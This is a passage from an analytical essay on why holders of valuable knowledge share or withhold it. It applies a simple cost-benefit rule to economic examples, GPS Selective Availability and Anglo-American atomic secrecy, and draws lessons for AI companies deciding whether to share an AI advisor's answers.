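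The recipient can also copy the advice for free. A country can't turn 10,000 vaccine doses into 20,000, but a government that receives a formula can pass it to ten others the same evening. The holder therefore has to consider everyone the answer might reach, so free copying can increase p and d even as it removes c.

The holder estimates all four terms, but a holder is rarely one person. Eisenhower and Congress, for example, would have estimated them differently for the uranium bank. The rule also doesn't show what a holder ought to do, because harm to people who go without counts only if the holder cares about it.

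### Three questions for an advisor

Some invented numbers, in millions of dollars, show how the terms change with the question and the recipient.

| Answer | Recipient | b | c | p | d | Does the holder share? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design for a malaria vaccine | A country with malaria | 40 | 0 | 5 | 1 | Yes |
| Next week's currency movement | Another trader | 40 at most | 0 | 60 | 0 | No |
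| Flaw in a rival's military software | The rival | 20 | 0 | 500 | 0 | No |
| Flaw in a rival's military software | An ally | 50 | 0 | 50 | 20 | No |

By sharing the vaccine design, the holder gains goodwill, some money from donors and fewer infected travellers. It loses a little because a drug company at home sells less. Since copying the design is free, the holder shares it, as the hopeful argument predicts. It would refuse if it had to supply doses at a cost of 60 instead.

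The holder of the currency forecast could make 100 by trading on it alone. If a second trader also has the forecast, both buy early, which pushes the price up sooner, and each makes only 40. The holder would therefore need at least 60 to make up for sharing the forecast, but the second trader would pay no more than the 40 it expects to make, so they can't agree on a price.

The software flaw lets the holder read a rival state's messages, and the holder values this access at 500. If the rival learns of the flaw, from the holder or anyone else, it will repair it. Telling an ally would bring return favours worth 50, but there is a 10% chance that the ally's copy reaches the rival (so p is 50) and a 5% chance that it reaches criminals, who would do 400 of damage to hospitals that run the same software (so d is 20). The holder refuses because p + d is 70, which is more than the 50 it would gain.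 If the ally tightened its security and halved both chances, p + d would fall to 35 and the holder would share.

### Profit that adds nothing to total wealth

Arrow and other economists had mostly worried that people would produce too little information. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, described why people might produce too much: some information enriches whoever has it first without making the world any richer.

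Hirshleifer's example is a community of identical people whose only commodity is corn. Each person has 100 units now. Next year, each will have 200 units if the year is good, which has a 60% chance, and 80 if it is bad. They can trade claims on next year's corn. A claim that pays one unit in a good year trades for 0.3 units of today's corn, and a claim that pays one unit in a bad year trades for 0.5.

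Now one person learns in secret that the year will be good. This person sells 80 bad-year claims, which the news has made worthless, for 40 units of today's corn, and uses the 40 to buy 133 more good-year claims. Next year the informed trader has 333 units instead of 200, and the extra 133 come entirely from other people's corn. Hirshleifer asks how much the community should pay an outsider to reveal which year is coming, and answers "None at all!" If everyone had learned the news at once, nobody would have bought the bad-year claims, and everyone would have ended up with the same 200 units they would have had without the news.

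Public knowledge becomes useful once people can act on it, for instance by choosing an investment that pays off in a good year over one that pays off in a bad year. But a trader who already knows that the year will be good has no reason to switch. While the news stays secret, prices don't change, so the trader can profit by continuing to produce claims that pay off only in a bad year and selling them to people who don't know they are worthless.

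This matches the currency forecast closely, but p doesn't last. The informed trader could do even better by putting everything into good-year claims and then announcing the news. At the old prices, a total wealth of 200 units buys 667 claims. Once the news is out, their price rises from 0.3 to 0.5 and the claims are worth 333 units, so the trader has a reason to share the news after placing the bet.

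Hirshleifer calls this kind of information foreknowledge, because time would have revealed it anyway. A discovery, such as a vaccine design, stays hidden until somebody finds it, but its finder can profit in the same way. Eli Whitney patented the cotton gin in 1794 and spent years trying, mostly without success, to stop others from using it. Hirshleifer points out that Whitney was the first to know how the machine would affect the prices of cotton and cotton land, and could have bet on that before telling anyone. But Whitney had little money to bet with, and many other events could have moved the price of cotton.

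An AI company has far more money than Whitney had. If its advisor finds a cheap substitute for an expensive metal, the company could bet against the metal's producers and publish the discovery afterwards. A sharing pledge with no deadline would allow this. A few weeks' delay would do recipients little harm for most discoveries, but a forecast is useless to them if it arrives after the holder has traded on it.

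Selling a forecast is sometimes better than keeping it secret because, as Hirshleifer notes, a seller isn't limited by what it can bet with its own money. A forecaster with little money who could make only 10 alone should sell to a rich trader who could make 90, provided the forecaster can prove that the forecast is good. The holders most likely to keep a forecast secret are therefore those rich enough to bet on it themselves.

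### Prizes in fixed supply

The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional goods" in 1976 but never defined it precisely. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, reconstructs Hirsch's idea as scarce goods whose supply can be increased little or not at all without lowering their quality. Examples include Old Master paintings and leadership jobs. If three attractive jobs are open, they go to the three best-qualified applicants. If everyone spends longer in education, the applicants have worked harder for the same three jobs.

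An AI answer is closer to a positional good in the sense used by the philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift than in Hirsch's sense, since anyone can make more copies. Brighouse and Swift use the term for goods whose value depends on how much of them other people have, such as education and legal representation. Tyssedal argues that Hirsch's idea is the more basic of the two, because people often want goods like these to win something in fixed supply.

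That explains how p can persist no matter how often the advice is copied. If both sides in a patent dispute get excellent AI legal advice, both argue better, but only one of them wins because there is still only one patent.

Hirsch's competition also weakens Drexler's argument from abundance, even if states don't care about outdoing one another. Tyssedal notes that this competition arises even among people who care nothing for status. Two states that want only to be comfortable will still compete if both want the same strait or island.

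### When a partner gains more

Scholars of international relations argued for years about whether this kind of competition stops states from cooperating. Liberal institutionalists held that the main obstacle was cheating, since no world government enforces agreements. They argued that international institutions could make cheating easier to spot and more harmful to the cheater, and that states that were better off under an agreement would then keep it. In reply, *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (Grieco, 1988) defended the older realist view that states also fear a partner who gains more than they do, because that partner may later become an enemy.

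Grieco expressed this as a formula, U = V − k(W − V), where U is the state's satisfaction, V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k measures how much the state minds a gap between the two. If an answer would earn its holder 10 and its recipient 30, the holder's satisfaction is 10 − 20k, so it shares if k is below 0.5 and refuses if k is higher. In the decision rule, k(W − V) is part of p. Grieco expected k to be higher for a long-standing adversary than for an ally, and higher for security than for trade.

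Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that this fear impedes cooperation between two states but showed that it matters much less when there are more. With the same numbers, if the holder and the recipient are the only two states, sharing leaves the holder 20 behind. If there are also 18 other states that gain nothing from the deal, the holder is still 20 behind the recipient but 10 ahead of each of the others, so a holder that worries about its general standing should share. Snidal allowed that the fear might still affect which states cooperate with each other when a few states dominate.

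*Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) attributes the fear to a state's circumstances rather than its preferences. States in this model want only to do well themselves. A partner's larger gain worries them when the partner could later use it against them, which depends on whether a state can gain by fighting. Suppose the holder would lose 200 if it were defeated in a war. If sharing the answer raises its chance of defeat by ten percentage points, p is 20, and the holder gives up a gain of 10 to avoid that loss. If the chance rises by only one point, p is 2 and the holder shares.

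The three debated these results in Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*. Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument, and that Powell's model, though constructive, left out other reasons states care about unequal gains. Snidal answered with a further proof that the fear of unequal gains weakens as the number of states grows, even without the assumptions Grieco had objected to.

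Powell's version seems the most useful for AI because it depends on what a rival could do with a lead, which is at least partly a factual question. The blog essay *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) draws on Powell to argue that realists and liberals in the older debate mistook an effect for a cause. They had assumed different preferences and then argued about those assumptions, which no evidence could settle.

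The essay also goes too far for AI answers by treating anything states might fight over as a dollar to divide, where more for one side means less for the other. That works for a border, but two states can each have a complete copy of the same vaccine design. The dollar comparison does apply to the things an answer might help them win.

Powell's focus on war may also be too narrow. In Fearon's model (*Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, 2018), weapons influence how states resolve disputes even when nobody attacks. If a lead in AI works similarly, its holder could have reason to withhold answers from a state it never expects to fight, because the two still bargain over trade and fishing rights.

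### Applying this to an advisor

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an oracle far more capable than people would be a source of immense power, even if it only answered questions. It might give whoever controlled it a "decisive strategic advantage", by which he meant a lead large enough to dominate the world.

For an advisor like that, p would be very large on all three accounts. The gap would concern security, so Grieco's k would be high. One or two holders would matter far more than the rest, which is the situation Snidal set aside. The lead could be used in war, which is Powell's condition. None of this applies to a single answer about malaria, but a right to ask unlimited questions is much closer to having the advisor itself. A holder that shares answers one at a time can withhold the few that matter to a rival.

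Bostrom also worried that the people in control might have no legitimate claim to such power and might not use it for the common good. The decision rule omits that danger because a holder doesn't count itself as a threat, though the countries that depend on the holder may well consider it one.

Most of those countries are not serious rivals of the leading holders. The United States doesn't fear that Malawi will overtake it, so Snidal's result should be good news for Malawi. But Malawi's copy could leak to a country that is a serious rival. If a holder gives a sensitive answer to 190 governments, and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking it to the holder's main rival, there is an 85% chance that the rival gets it. A leak of uranium or vaccine doses would have lost the holder only one shipment, whereas a single leaked copy gives the rival the whole answer. Small countries might therefore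 be denied sensitive answers because of a rivalry they have no part in.

### Forceps under the floorboards

The Chamberlens' obstetric forceps, which the family kept secret for more than a century, are a fairly clean test of the rule. Any competent smith who had seen a pair could presumably have made another, so the design cost almost nothing to share. The benefit to others was large because, as Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe, the alternatives in a difficult birth included often fatal caesarean sections and attempts to break the mother's pubic bone.

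A concern for safety doesn't explain the family's secrecy very well. Forceps could be dangerous in untrained hands, but a family worried about injuries would have trained other practitioners. Hugh Chamberlen instead tried to sell the secret in Paris in 1670. Paris doctors didn't compete for patients in London, so p was low there, and a buyer's money would have raised b. Soon afterwards he described p himself, writing that he could not publish the method without injuring his father and brothers, who practised the same art.

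Jan Palfijn independently invented an instrument that ended the Chamberlen family's advantage without any decision by the family. In 1813 a visitor to the family's old house in Essex found three pairs of the original forceps under a trapdoor. By then the design had been ordinary medical equipment for decades.

### A signal made worse on purpose

GPS satellites broadcast to everyone below them, and adding a receiver doesn't reduce the service for others. But until May 2000, the American military deliberately added an error to the civilian signal under a policy called Selective Availability. A civilian receiver could be wrong by about 100 metres. Military receivers with the right keys removed the error, and the United States gave keys to allied forces.

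Supplying the accurate signal to civilians would never have cost extra, so c explains neither why the military withheld it nor why it later stopped doing so. The military wanted to prevent an enemy from guiding weapons with American satellites. During the Gulf War of 1990–91, it turned off the error it had added to the civilian signal because it was short of military receivers and many of its own troops were carrying civilian ones. For those months b exceeded p + d, even though Iraq could also use the better signal.

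President Bill Clinton ended the policy on 1 May 2000. The White House said that civilian users would get positions up to ten times more accurate, and that the military had shown it could deny the signal to a particular region when national security required it. The error also gave less protection than before, because ground stations, including some run by the US Coast Guard, were broadcasting corrections that let nearby receivers cancel most of it. The number of civilian users had also grown, so more people would benefit from an accurate signal.

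It is hard to infer the military's motive from who got the degraded GPS signal. American hikers got it too, though they were neither rivals nor a danger to anyone, because the military couldn't give them a good signal without giving it to everybody. Once it could deny the signal to one region at a time, it no longer needed to degrade it for the whole world. An AI company that offers hosted access can already refuse users one by one, so it has less excuse for a blanket refusal, and we can infer more about its reasons from whom it refuses.

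GPS doesn't separate p from d very well, because both terms concern the same enemy using the same signal for the same purpose. An enemy missile that lands on target does harm, and it also means that American missiles are no longer the only accurate ones.

### Telling advantage from danger

Protecting an advantage and preventing misuse are easier to tell apart as motives when the recipient is either a rival or a danger, but not both. A careful competitor with good security has a high p and a low d, while a friendly government with poorly secured computers has the reverse, as long as the leaks would go to criminals rather than to the holder's main rival. A holder that shares with the government but not the competitor is protecting its advantage, and one that does the opposite is worried about misuse.

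A change in circumstances can be just as revealing, because events that reduce one term often leave the other alone.

| What happens | If the holder is protecting an advantage | If the holder fears misuse |
|---|---|---|
| A careful competitor asks | Refuses | Shares |
| A careless friend asks | Shares | Refuses |
| Someone finds a reliable way to block misuse | Keeps refusing | Starts sharing |
| The main rival gets the answer by itself and keeps it private | Starts sharing with others | Keeps refusing |
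| Someone publishes the answer | Has no reason left to refuse | Has little reason left to refuse |

The holder stops refusing to share the answer once it is published, whether the motive was to protect a lead over its main rival or to keep the answer from criminals, so publication is weak evidence of which motive the holder had. The rival's private discovery of the answer is better evidence, because it removes the lead but leaves criminals who still lack the answer as dangerous as before.

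Whether a holder would share for money is weaker evidence of its motive than it seems. A high enough payment could in principle outweigh either term, and a holder that doesn't bear the harm itself may set d far too low. Refusing every offer also fits both motives. In the currency forecast example, a purely commercial holder can turn down any amount a rival could afford.

A holder's stated reasons are even weaker evidence. Danger is a more respectable reason to refuse than competitive advantage, so a company protecting its lead has an incentive to cite misuse even when it doesn't expect any. Its treatment of older models is harder to fake. Once the company has a better model, the old one is much less useful to a rival, so a company that cared only about its lead should become more willing to release it. But a model that can help somebody make a biological weapon doesn't become safer because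 a better one exists, so a company worried about weapons should keep it restricted until defences have caught up.

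## Why did the United States stop sharing atomic knowledge with Britain?

From late 1942 until 1958, with a partial break in the last two years of the war, the United States kept much of its knowledge of how to build an atomic bomb from Britain. Britain was a close ally whose scientists had supplied some of that knowledge, and the United States would still have had the knowledge after sharing it. Free copying was therefore not enough to make sharing easy in this case.

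### Britain turns down a partnership

Britain was the first to refuse to cooperate. In the spring of 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a moderate amount of uranium-235 would make an extremely powerful bomb. By July 1941 a committee of British scientists had set out how to build one and recommended working with the United States, where research was less urgent. But when President Roosevelt proposed a joint project, British leaders showed little interest. They thought they were ahead in the science, according to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*. They also feared that the Americans, who had not yet entered the war, would let secrets slip, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *British Nuclear Program* (2017), although Soviet spies had already got into the British project by then.

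Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, didn't want to press the Americans to build the first plant for separating uranium-235, because whoever owned one could dictate terms to everybody else. However much he trusted his neighbour, he was "very much averse" to putting himself "completely at his mercy".

Within a year the American project had overtaken Britain's. Britain lacked the steel and skilled workers for even a pilot plant, while the American effort was growing into the Manhattan Project. In July 1942 Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British project, warned Churchill that the country's early research was "a dwindling asset". Britain now wanted a partnership that the Americans had less use for. Each country lost interest in sharing when it thought it was ahead, as one would expect from the opposing argument, and each cited the other's poor security.

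### Only what the British could use now

James Conant and Vannevar Bush, two scientists who ran American war research, argued for restricting atomic exchange with Britain. Conant made the case to Bush in writing on 14 December 1942. The next day, Bush (1942) made much the same argument to the vice president, the secretary of war and the army's chief of staff in *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs*.

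Bush argued that the only reason for allies to exchange military secrets is to help win the war they are fighting. The British had said they could not build production plants during the war, so knowledge about production would not help them fight it. Cutting them off would also make secrets easier to keep.

Bush described three options: stop all exchange, share everything, or share only what the recipient could use at once. He preferred the last, which would have worked like this:

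| Subject | What Britain would get |
|---|---|
| Separating uranium-235 by diffusion, which the British were also developing | Everything |
| Separating it with magnets, which they were not | Nothing |
| Making plutonium and heavy water | Research results, but no plant designs |
| Work at the secret bomb-design laboratory | Nothing |

Bush also considered what Britain and Canada might do in return. Canada could hold back uranium ore and half a ton of heavy water a month from a plant that the United States had paid for. Bush expected planned American plants to make several times as much heavy water by January 1944, so losing the Canadian supply would slow the programme without crippling it. He was less sure about the ore. His argument did not mention the cost of supplying the information.

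Bush's report also suggests a commercial motive. Atomic power, he wrote, could "greatly influence the entire world economic relationship", and the United States had to be among the countries that used it. In *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) says that Bush and Conant both suspected the British of wanting scientific and commercial prestige after the war. Conant left that suspicion out of his letter, so the stated concern for secrecy may not have been the only motive.

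Roosevelt approved the restricted plan at the end of December, and Conant gave the British the new rules in January 1943. In February Churchill complained in a telegram to Roosevelt's aide Harry Hopkins that the War Department wanted to hear about British experiments "while refusing altogether any information about theirs" (Hopkins papers, published by the State Department, 1943).

### The price of getting back in

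Churchill kept pressing Roosevelt and had persuaded him by the middle of 1943. On 19 August the two leaders secretly signed the Quebec Agreement. They agreed that their countries would never use the bomb against each other, and that neither would use it against anyone else or give third parties information about it without the other's consent.

In return, Britain let the American president decide what industrial or commercial advantages it could have from atomic energy after the war. In the fourth clause of the Quebec Agreement, Churchill "expressly disclaims any interest" in them beyond what the president considers fair.

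The clause is the best evidence that commercial advantage mattered to the Americans, because a British promise not to compete would not keep a secret from Germany or the Soviet Union. The reason given in the clause was that the United States was carrying the "heavy burden of production", which is partly a complaint about first-copy cost. The Americans expected to spend about $400 million on the project and didn't want another country to turn the results into an industry without paying. They could have held this view even if they had never thought of Britain as a rival.

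The agreement promised "full and effective interchange" of research between people working on the same part of the project, but for large plants the two sides would make special arrangements as needed. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project and disliked the British, used this wording to withhold engineering know-how, as his biographer Robert Norris explains in a comment on Wellerstein's article. Nineteen scientists from the British project worked at the bomb laboratory in Los Alamos and made major contributions. But the British were almost entirely absent from Hanford, where the Americans produced plutonium, although the physicist James Chadwick visited once.

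### A promise hardly anyone had seen

In September 1944, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, Churchill and Roosevelt agreed in a memorandum that "full collaboration" for military and commercial purposes would continue after Japan's defeat unless both countries agreed to end it. According to Brown, Roosevelt never told anyone in his government about the memorandum. Bush learned from a conversation at the White House that the two leaders had settled something, and he told Conant he was "much disturbed" (*Memorandum to Dr. Conant*, 1944, Atomic Archive). Roosevelt had negotiated postwar relations without his advisers, while Cherwell had been there to advise Churchill.

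Roosevelt died the following April. His successor, Harry Truman, signed a new statement with the British and Canadian prime ministers in November 1945, calling for "full and effective cooperation". The three governments soon disagreed about what that phrase meant. Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum, describes the dispute.

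Britain planned to build large reactors to make plutonium, and Prime Minister Clement Attlee wanted American help. He argued that Britain had given up its own work during the war and was entitled to the results. President Truman replied that their joint statement on atomic cooperation covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him it included designs for a plutonium plant. American negotiators worried about building such reactors in a country so exposed to attack. They also said the UN Charter would require them to register a new agreement, which might disrupt talks on international control of atomic energy.

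Attlee observed that the Americans cooperated much more willingly over uranium, which benefited them, than over information, which benefited Britain. The negotiations had broken down by the end of April 1946, more than three months before the McMahon Act, the law usually blamed for ending the exchange, was signed.

### Restricted data

That law was the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, also called the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon. His original bill allowed some exchange of scientific information with other countries. In February 1946, the press reported a Soviet spy ring in Canada. According to *Liminal 1946* (Wellerstein, 2013), Groves had leaked the story himself. He wasn't very worried about the ring, because he had kept the Canadians away from anything he thought important. But the news badly damaged the campaign against atomic secrecy. The Canadian investigation also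 exposed Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked at the wartime laboratory in Montreal.

Congress changed the title of the bill's Section 10 from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information". In April a Senate committee added a legal category, "restricted data", which covered almost everything about making atomic weapons, producing fissile material and using that material to generate power, unless the government decided it was safe to publish. The House of Representatives added death as a possible penalty for betraying restricted data. Section 10 also barred exchanging information about industrial uses with any other country until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards against weapons were working.

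The Act made no exception for Britain. Truman signed it in August 1946, and in January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build a bomb. The foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, told them that Britain could not "acquiesce in an American monopoly".

### Paying in uranium

The British still had uranium ore, which the Americans needed and could not copy. Since July 1946 the two countries had split new ore equally, most of it from the Belgian Congo. Britain had no plants to use its half, so about 3,200 tons piled up there while the American bomb programme ran short of ore.

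In 1947 leading members of Congress learned what the Quebec Agreement contained. According to *Memorandum of Conversation*, a record kept by Secretary of Defense James Forrestal, State Department officials told Senators Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper that they would try to end the British veto over the bomb and get most of the uranium out of Britain. Vandenberg said that if this failed, he would have to propose conditions on long-term aid to Britain, which was close to bankruptcy.

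American officials then discussed whether to offer information in return. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the American Members* (1947) record that the department did not want to link information formally to ore. But one of its officials, Edmund Gullion, objected that a draft with no offer of information gave the British no particular reason to part with their stockpile. The lawyers also had to find a way around Section 10, and the officials settled on the argument that the Act's main aim was national security, so an exchange that helped the United States could be legal.

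In January 1948 the United States, Britain and Canada agreed on a *modus vivendi*, an informal arrangement. The United States got all of the Congo's uranium output for two years and most of the British stockpile. Britain got information in nine agreed areas. The Quebec Agreement lapsed, which ended Britain's veto over American use of the bomb and the American president's say over British industrial use of atomic energy. In *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)* (1948), Robert Lovett assured a congressional committee that the exchange of information was "heavily loaded in our favor". He was trying to please senators who disliked sharing, so he may have exaggerated, but Arneson also wrote later that the Americans shared less in practice than Britain wanted.

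The Americans did share some knowledge once they could trade it for something scarce. A country without uranium, or influence over the people who mined it, would have had much less to bargain with.

### A spy, a test and a satellite

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the British pressed for complete collaboration. According to TIME's *Atomic Age Bombs for Britain*, they proposed that the United States make the bombs for both countries and Canada for at least three years, while Britain suspended production and continued its research. In return, the British wanted a full exchange of information and some bombs stored on their soil.

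In early 1950 Klaus Fuchs, a senior physicist in the British programme who had worked at Los Alamos, confessed to spying for the Soviet Union. The talks on atomic cooperation went into what Secretary of State Dean Acheson later called "a deep freezer". In 1951 Donald Maclean fled to Moscow. He had handled atomic affairs at the British embassy in Washington and had officially told the Americans that Britain was going to build atomic weapons.

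Britain tested its own bomb on 3 October 1952, after the United States refused to let it use a site in Nevada. The British expected cooperation to resume, but less than a month later the Americans tested a hydrogen bomb, which put them well ahead again. A new Atomic Energy Act in 1954 loosened the rules, but it still kept weapon design out of the two countries' 1955 agreement, the defence minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1956).

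In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which suggested that its missiles were more advanced than America's. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan wrote to President Eisenhower proposing that Britain and the United States pool their efforts, and Eisenhower agreed to seek closer collaboration. Britain successfully tested a hydrogen bomb that November.

Congress changed the law in 1958, limiting the exchange of weapons data to countries that had already made substantial progress with nuclear weapons (Lowry, 2018). The agreement that followed on 3 July, which the UK government published as *Cooperation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defense Purposes* (1958), states in its opening lines that both countries had made such progress. The United States then gave Britain detailed drawings and material specifications for many of its most modern hydrogen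 bombs, according to the London Review of Books' *Britain's Thermonuclear Bluff*.

### Why 1958?

Historians and politicians have blamed the break on a wish to stay ahead, fear of spies, Congress's ignorance of Roosevelt's promises, and domestic politics. All of these explanations can explain a refusal in 1946. They differ more in when they imply sharing should have resumed.

| Explanation | When should sharing have resumed? | What happened then |
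|---|---|---|
| The United States wanted to stay ahead of Britain | From 1952, at least for ordinary atomic bombs | Weapon designs stayed secret for six more years |
| It feared that Britain would leak secrets to the Soviet Union | From 1949, for whatever the Soviet Union already knew | The talks collapsed in 1950 |
| Congress didn't know about the wartime promises | In 1947, when its leaders found out | They demanded uranium and an end to the British veto |
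| Voters and politicians opposed sharing | When something frightened them more than spies did | Sputnik flew in 1957, and Congress changed the law in 1958 |

Congress's ignorance of the Quebec Agreement is the weakest explanation. *The Atomic Bomb and the Special Relationship* (Kimball, 2022) reports, from the diaries of Churchill's doctor, that McMahon told Churchill in 1952 that if Congress had known of the agreement, "the Act would not have been passed". This was polite, but the evidence points the other way. Vandenberg and Hickenlooper, who had both sat on the committee that rewrote McMahon's bill, wanted to get rid of the agreement when they found out about it in 1947. Ignorance may explain why the Act didn't mention Britain, but not why Truman had already turned Attlee down.

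Conant had worried about leaks in 1942, and Fuchs proved him right. But Fuchs's confession was also a sign that the Soviet Union already had what he knew, so keeping the same facts from Britain no longer protected much. Only newer secrets were still at risk, and in 1950 these included early work on the hydrogen bomb. By 1958 the Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs too. Lowry writes that British security mattered less once the Soviet Union seemed to be ahead, which fits the leak explanation reasonably well for 1958.

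The wish to stay ahead best explains which countries Congress was willing to share with. Under the 1958 law, the United States would give weapon designs only to a country that had already made substantial progress on its own. This condition makes sense if the knowledge was valuable because other countries lacked it. Britain had built its own bombs by then, so the United States had little left to gain by refusing to share.

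A government that cared only about the spread of nuclear weapons could also have set this condition. Giving designs to Britain did not create a new nuclear power, whereas giving them to France, which had not yet tested a bomb, would have helped to create one. The wish to stay ahead also does not easily explain why the designs Britain received were so good. The *London Review of Books* article argues that Britain's claim to a working hydrogen bomb rested partly on bluff. If so, the Americans gave away a larger lead than they realised, and a holder's guess about what the recipient already has can matter as much as the truth.

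Domestic politics fits the timing best, but that is weak evidence, because some change in the political mood precedes almost any decision. The stronger evidence is that the president's support wasn't enough to restore full sharing. Baylis notes that Eisenhower thought the McMahon Act had been a mistake, yet he was in office for five years before Congress allowed a full exchange. His adviser on atomic affairs, Lewis Strauss, was also less willing to share than he was.

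The Americans probably decided what to withhold mainly to protect their military advantage. Commercial advantage was a serious concern mainly during the war, and fear of leaks strengthened the case for refusing. Politics then kept the restrictions in place for some years after they had stopped protecting much. Sputnik made a stronger ally more valuable to the United States, which by then had less to lose by sharing.

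### What the refusal achieved

Britain built a bomb despite the refusal, and it is hard to say how long the refusal delayed it. British scientists had brought a good deal of knowledge home from Los Alamos, in memory and in notebooks. None of them had seen the whole project, so William Penney, who led the British work, began by pooling what they knew in a document called "Plutonium Weapon – General Description". The resulting bomb followed the American plutonium design.

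Plutonium seems to have been the slower part of the project. Britain's first production reactor started up in 1950 and was producing usable plutonium by 1952, the year of the test. Groves had kept back the knowledge of how to run a plant like Hanford. American help might have shortened the nearly six years between the decision and the test by a year or more, but Britain would still have had to build the reactors when its economy had little money or material to spare.

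The policy failed to keep the bomb from the Soviet Union, the country the Americans most wanted to exclude. Fuchs had passed on the design from inside Los Alamos, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb three years before Britain did.

The United States had the uranium it wanted by 1948, and it no longer needed British consent to use the bomb. Britain might not have agreed to either so easily if it had already had all the information.

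Britain and the United States also each paid for much of the same work. Britain built its own reactors and laboratories and ran its own tests, then modelled its weapons on American designs after 1958. The joint production Britain proposed after the Soviet test would have avoided some of this expense.

The damage to trust is harder to measure. Brown concludes that Britain built nuclear weapons partly because it distrusted the United States and wanted to remain a great power. American bombers had been stationed in Britain since 1948, and the British feared this made them a target, but they did not know the American war plan. They wanted a hydrogen bomb partly to gain some influence over American policy. The deal that followed instead gave the United States substantial power over British policy, as the *London Review of Books* article points out.

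## Which nuclear knowledge was released, and which was kept back?

On 12 August 1945, six days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the American army released a book-length account of how it had made the bomb. Henry Smyth, a Princeton physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project, wrote it. Ten years later the United States was telling the world how to build reactors, although it still kept weapon designs from Britain. The United States was willing to share a good deal of nuclear knowledge, and its choices about what to share are better evidence of its motives than its refusals.

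### A book with the engineering left out

The Smyth Report explained the basic principles of the bomb but left out the technical details. Readers learned that the project had separated uranium-235 by several methods and made plutonium in reactors, but not how to build the equipment. Kleemans (2023), in *Dreams of Declassification*, treats the report as drawing the first official line between open and secret nuclear knowledge.

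They learned nothing about implosion, the technique of squeezing a ball of plutonium with explosives until it detonates. According to Wellerstein, officials first put implosion among the secrets they would never release. In 1951 they released the idea because prosecutors wanted to use it as evidence in the spying trial of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg.

Even the principles helped foreign scientists. Jacob Kistemaker, a young Dutch physicist, had a copy of the report for 24 hours in October 1945 and read it through the night. He recalled that it made some European physicists want to break the secrecy for themselves.

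Senator McMahon's first bill would have drawn a similar line in law, leaving basic science free and restricting technical information. Congress gave up on this because it couldn't find the boundary between the two. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* quotes one witness as saying that they "run into one another in indescribable confusion". The final Act restricted nearly everything, and officials then released items one at a time. The Act even covered ideas that private citizens came up with on their own. In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, asked *Scientific American* to cut several sentences about the hydrogen bomb from an article, and the magazine destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed.

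### Releasing what Russia already had

American, British and Canadian officials met regularly to decide what to release. In 1948 they agreed that they could not keep a scientific fact secret indefinitely, since any competent enemy would eventually work it out. Once that happened, secrecy would only slow down their own scientists and friendly countries.

Norway produced heavy water, which helps a reactor run on natural uranium, and the Dutch had ten tons of uranium oxide that they had hidden during the war. The two countries pooled these materials for a joint research reactor, which started up in July 1951. In February 1950, while the Norwegians were still building it, the officials decided to declassify low-power reactors completely.

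High-power reactors were treated differently because they make more plutonium. A reactor produces roughly one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day, and the Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms. A 100-megawatt reactor could make that much in 60 days, while a one-megawatt reactor would need more than 16 years.

In February 1953 the United States similarly declassified most of the design of the calutron, a machine that separates uranium-235 with magnets. It kept back the curved caps that stopped the high-voltage source from discharging, which had been especially hard to get right. Kistemaker had by then built a calutron in Amsterdam and worked out the caps himself, and an American visitor who saw them said, "Ah, you found it."

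Kistemaker believed that the Dutch machine had forced the Americans to publish, but Kleemans thinks he overestimated its effect. In 1950 the officials had already given up on keeping milligram quantities of enriched uranium secret, because the Soviet Union had probably made some. They had also said that secrecy was meant to keep the greatest possible military lead over Russia, and they assumed that other countries were too far behind to be a threat. Officials protecting that lead could release knowledge that might help a small country towards a bomb, as long as it didn't help the Soviet Union catch up.

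The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made it easier to release nuclear information. Officials no longer had to show that publication would do no harm to national defence, only that it posed no "undue risk". In August 1955 delegates from more than 70 countries met in Geneva for a UN conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War presented reactor designs and measurements that had been secret, and the Americans displayed a small working reactor they had flown in.

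The Americans had good reasons to share reactor designs. Their companies wanted to build and sell reactors, which they couldn't do while the designs were secret. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, also argued in 1965 that other countries had their own uranium and scientists, and that if the United States refused to help them, another supplier might do so without insisting on peaceful use. Sharing gave the United States some influence over what recipients did.

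Reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from used reactor fuel, fits the pattern less well. Scientists described the chemistry openly at Geneva, and supplier countries did not try to restrict the technology until the 1970s. By the early 1980s, American officials thought that some of the releases since 1955 had helped other countries move towards weapons more than anyone had expected. Congress gave the Department of Energy power to limit the circulation of some declassified information, but this could not affect copies already in public libraries.

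### Keeping the gas centrifuge secret

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium, which means raising its share of uranium-235. It spins uranium gas in a cylinder at around the speed of sound or faster, so the heavier atoms drift towards the wall. One machine enriches the gas only slightly, so a plant links thousands of them in a chain called a cascade.

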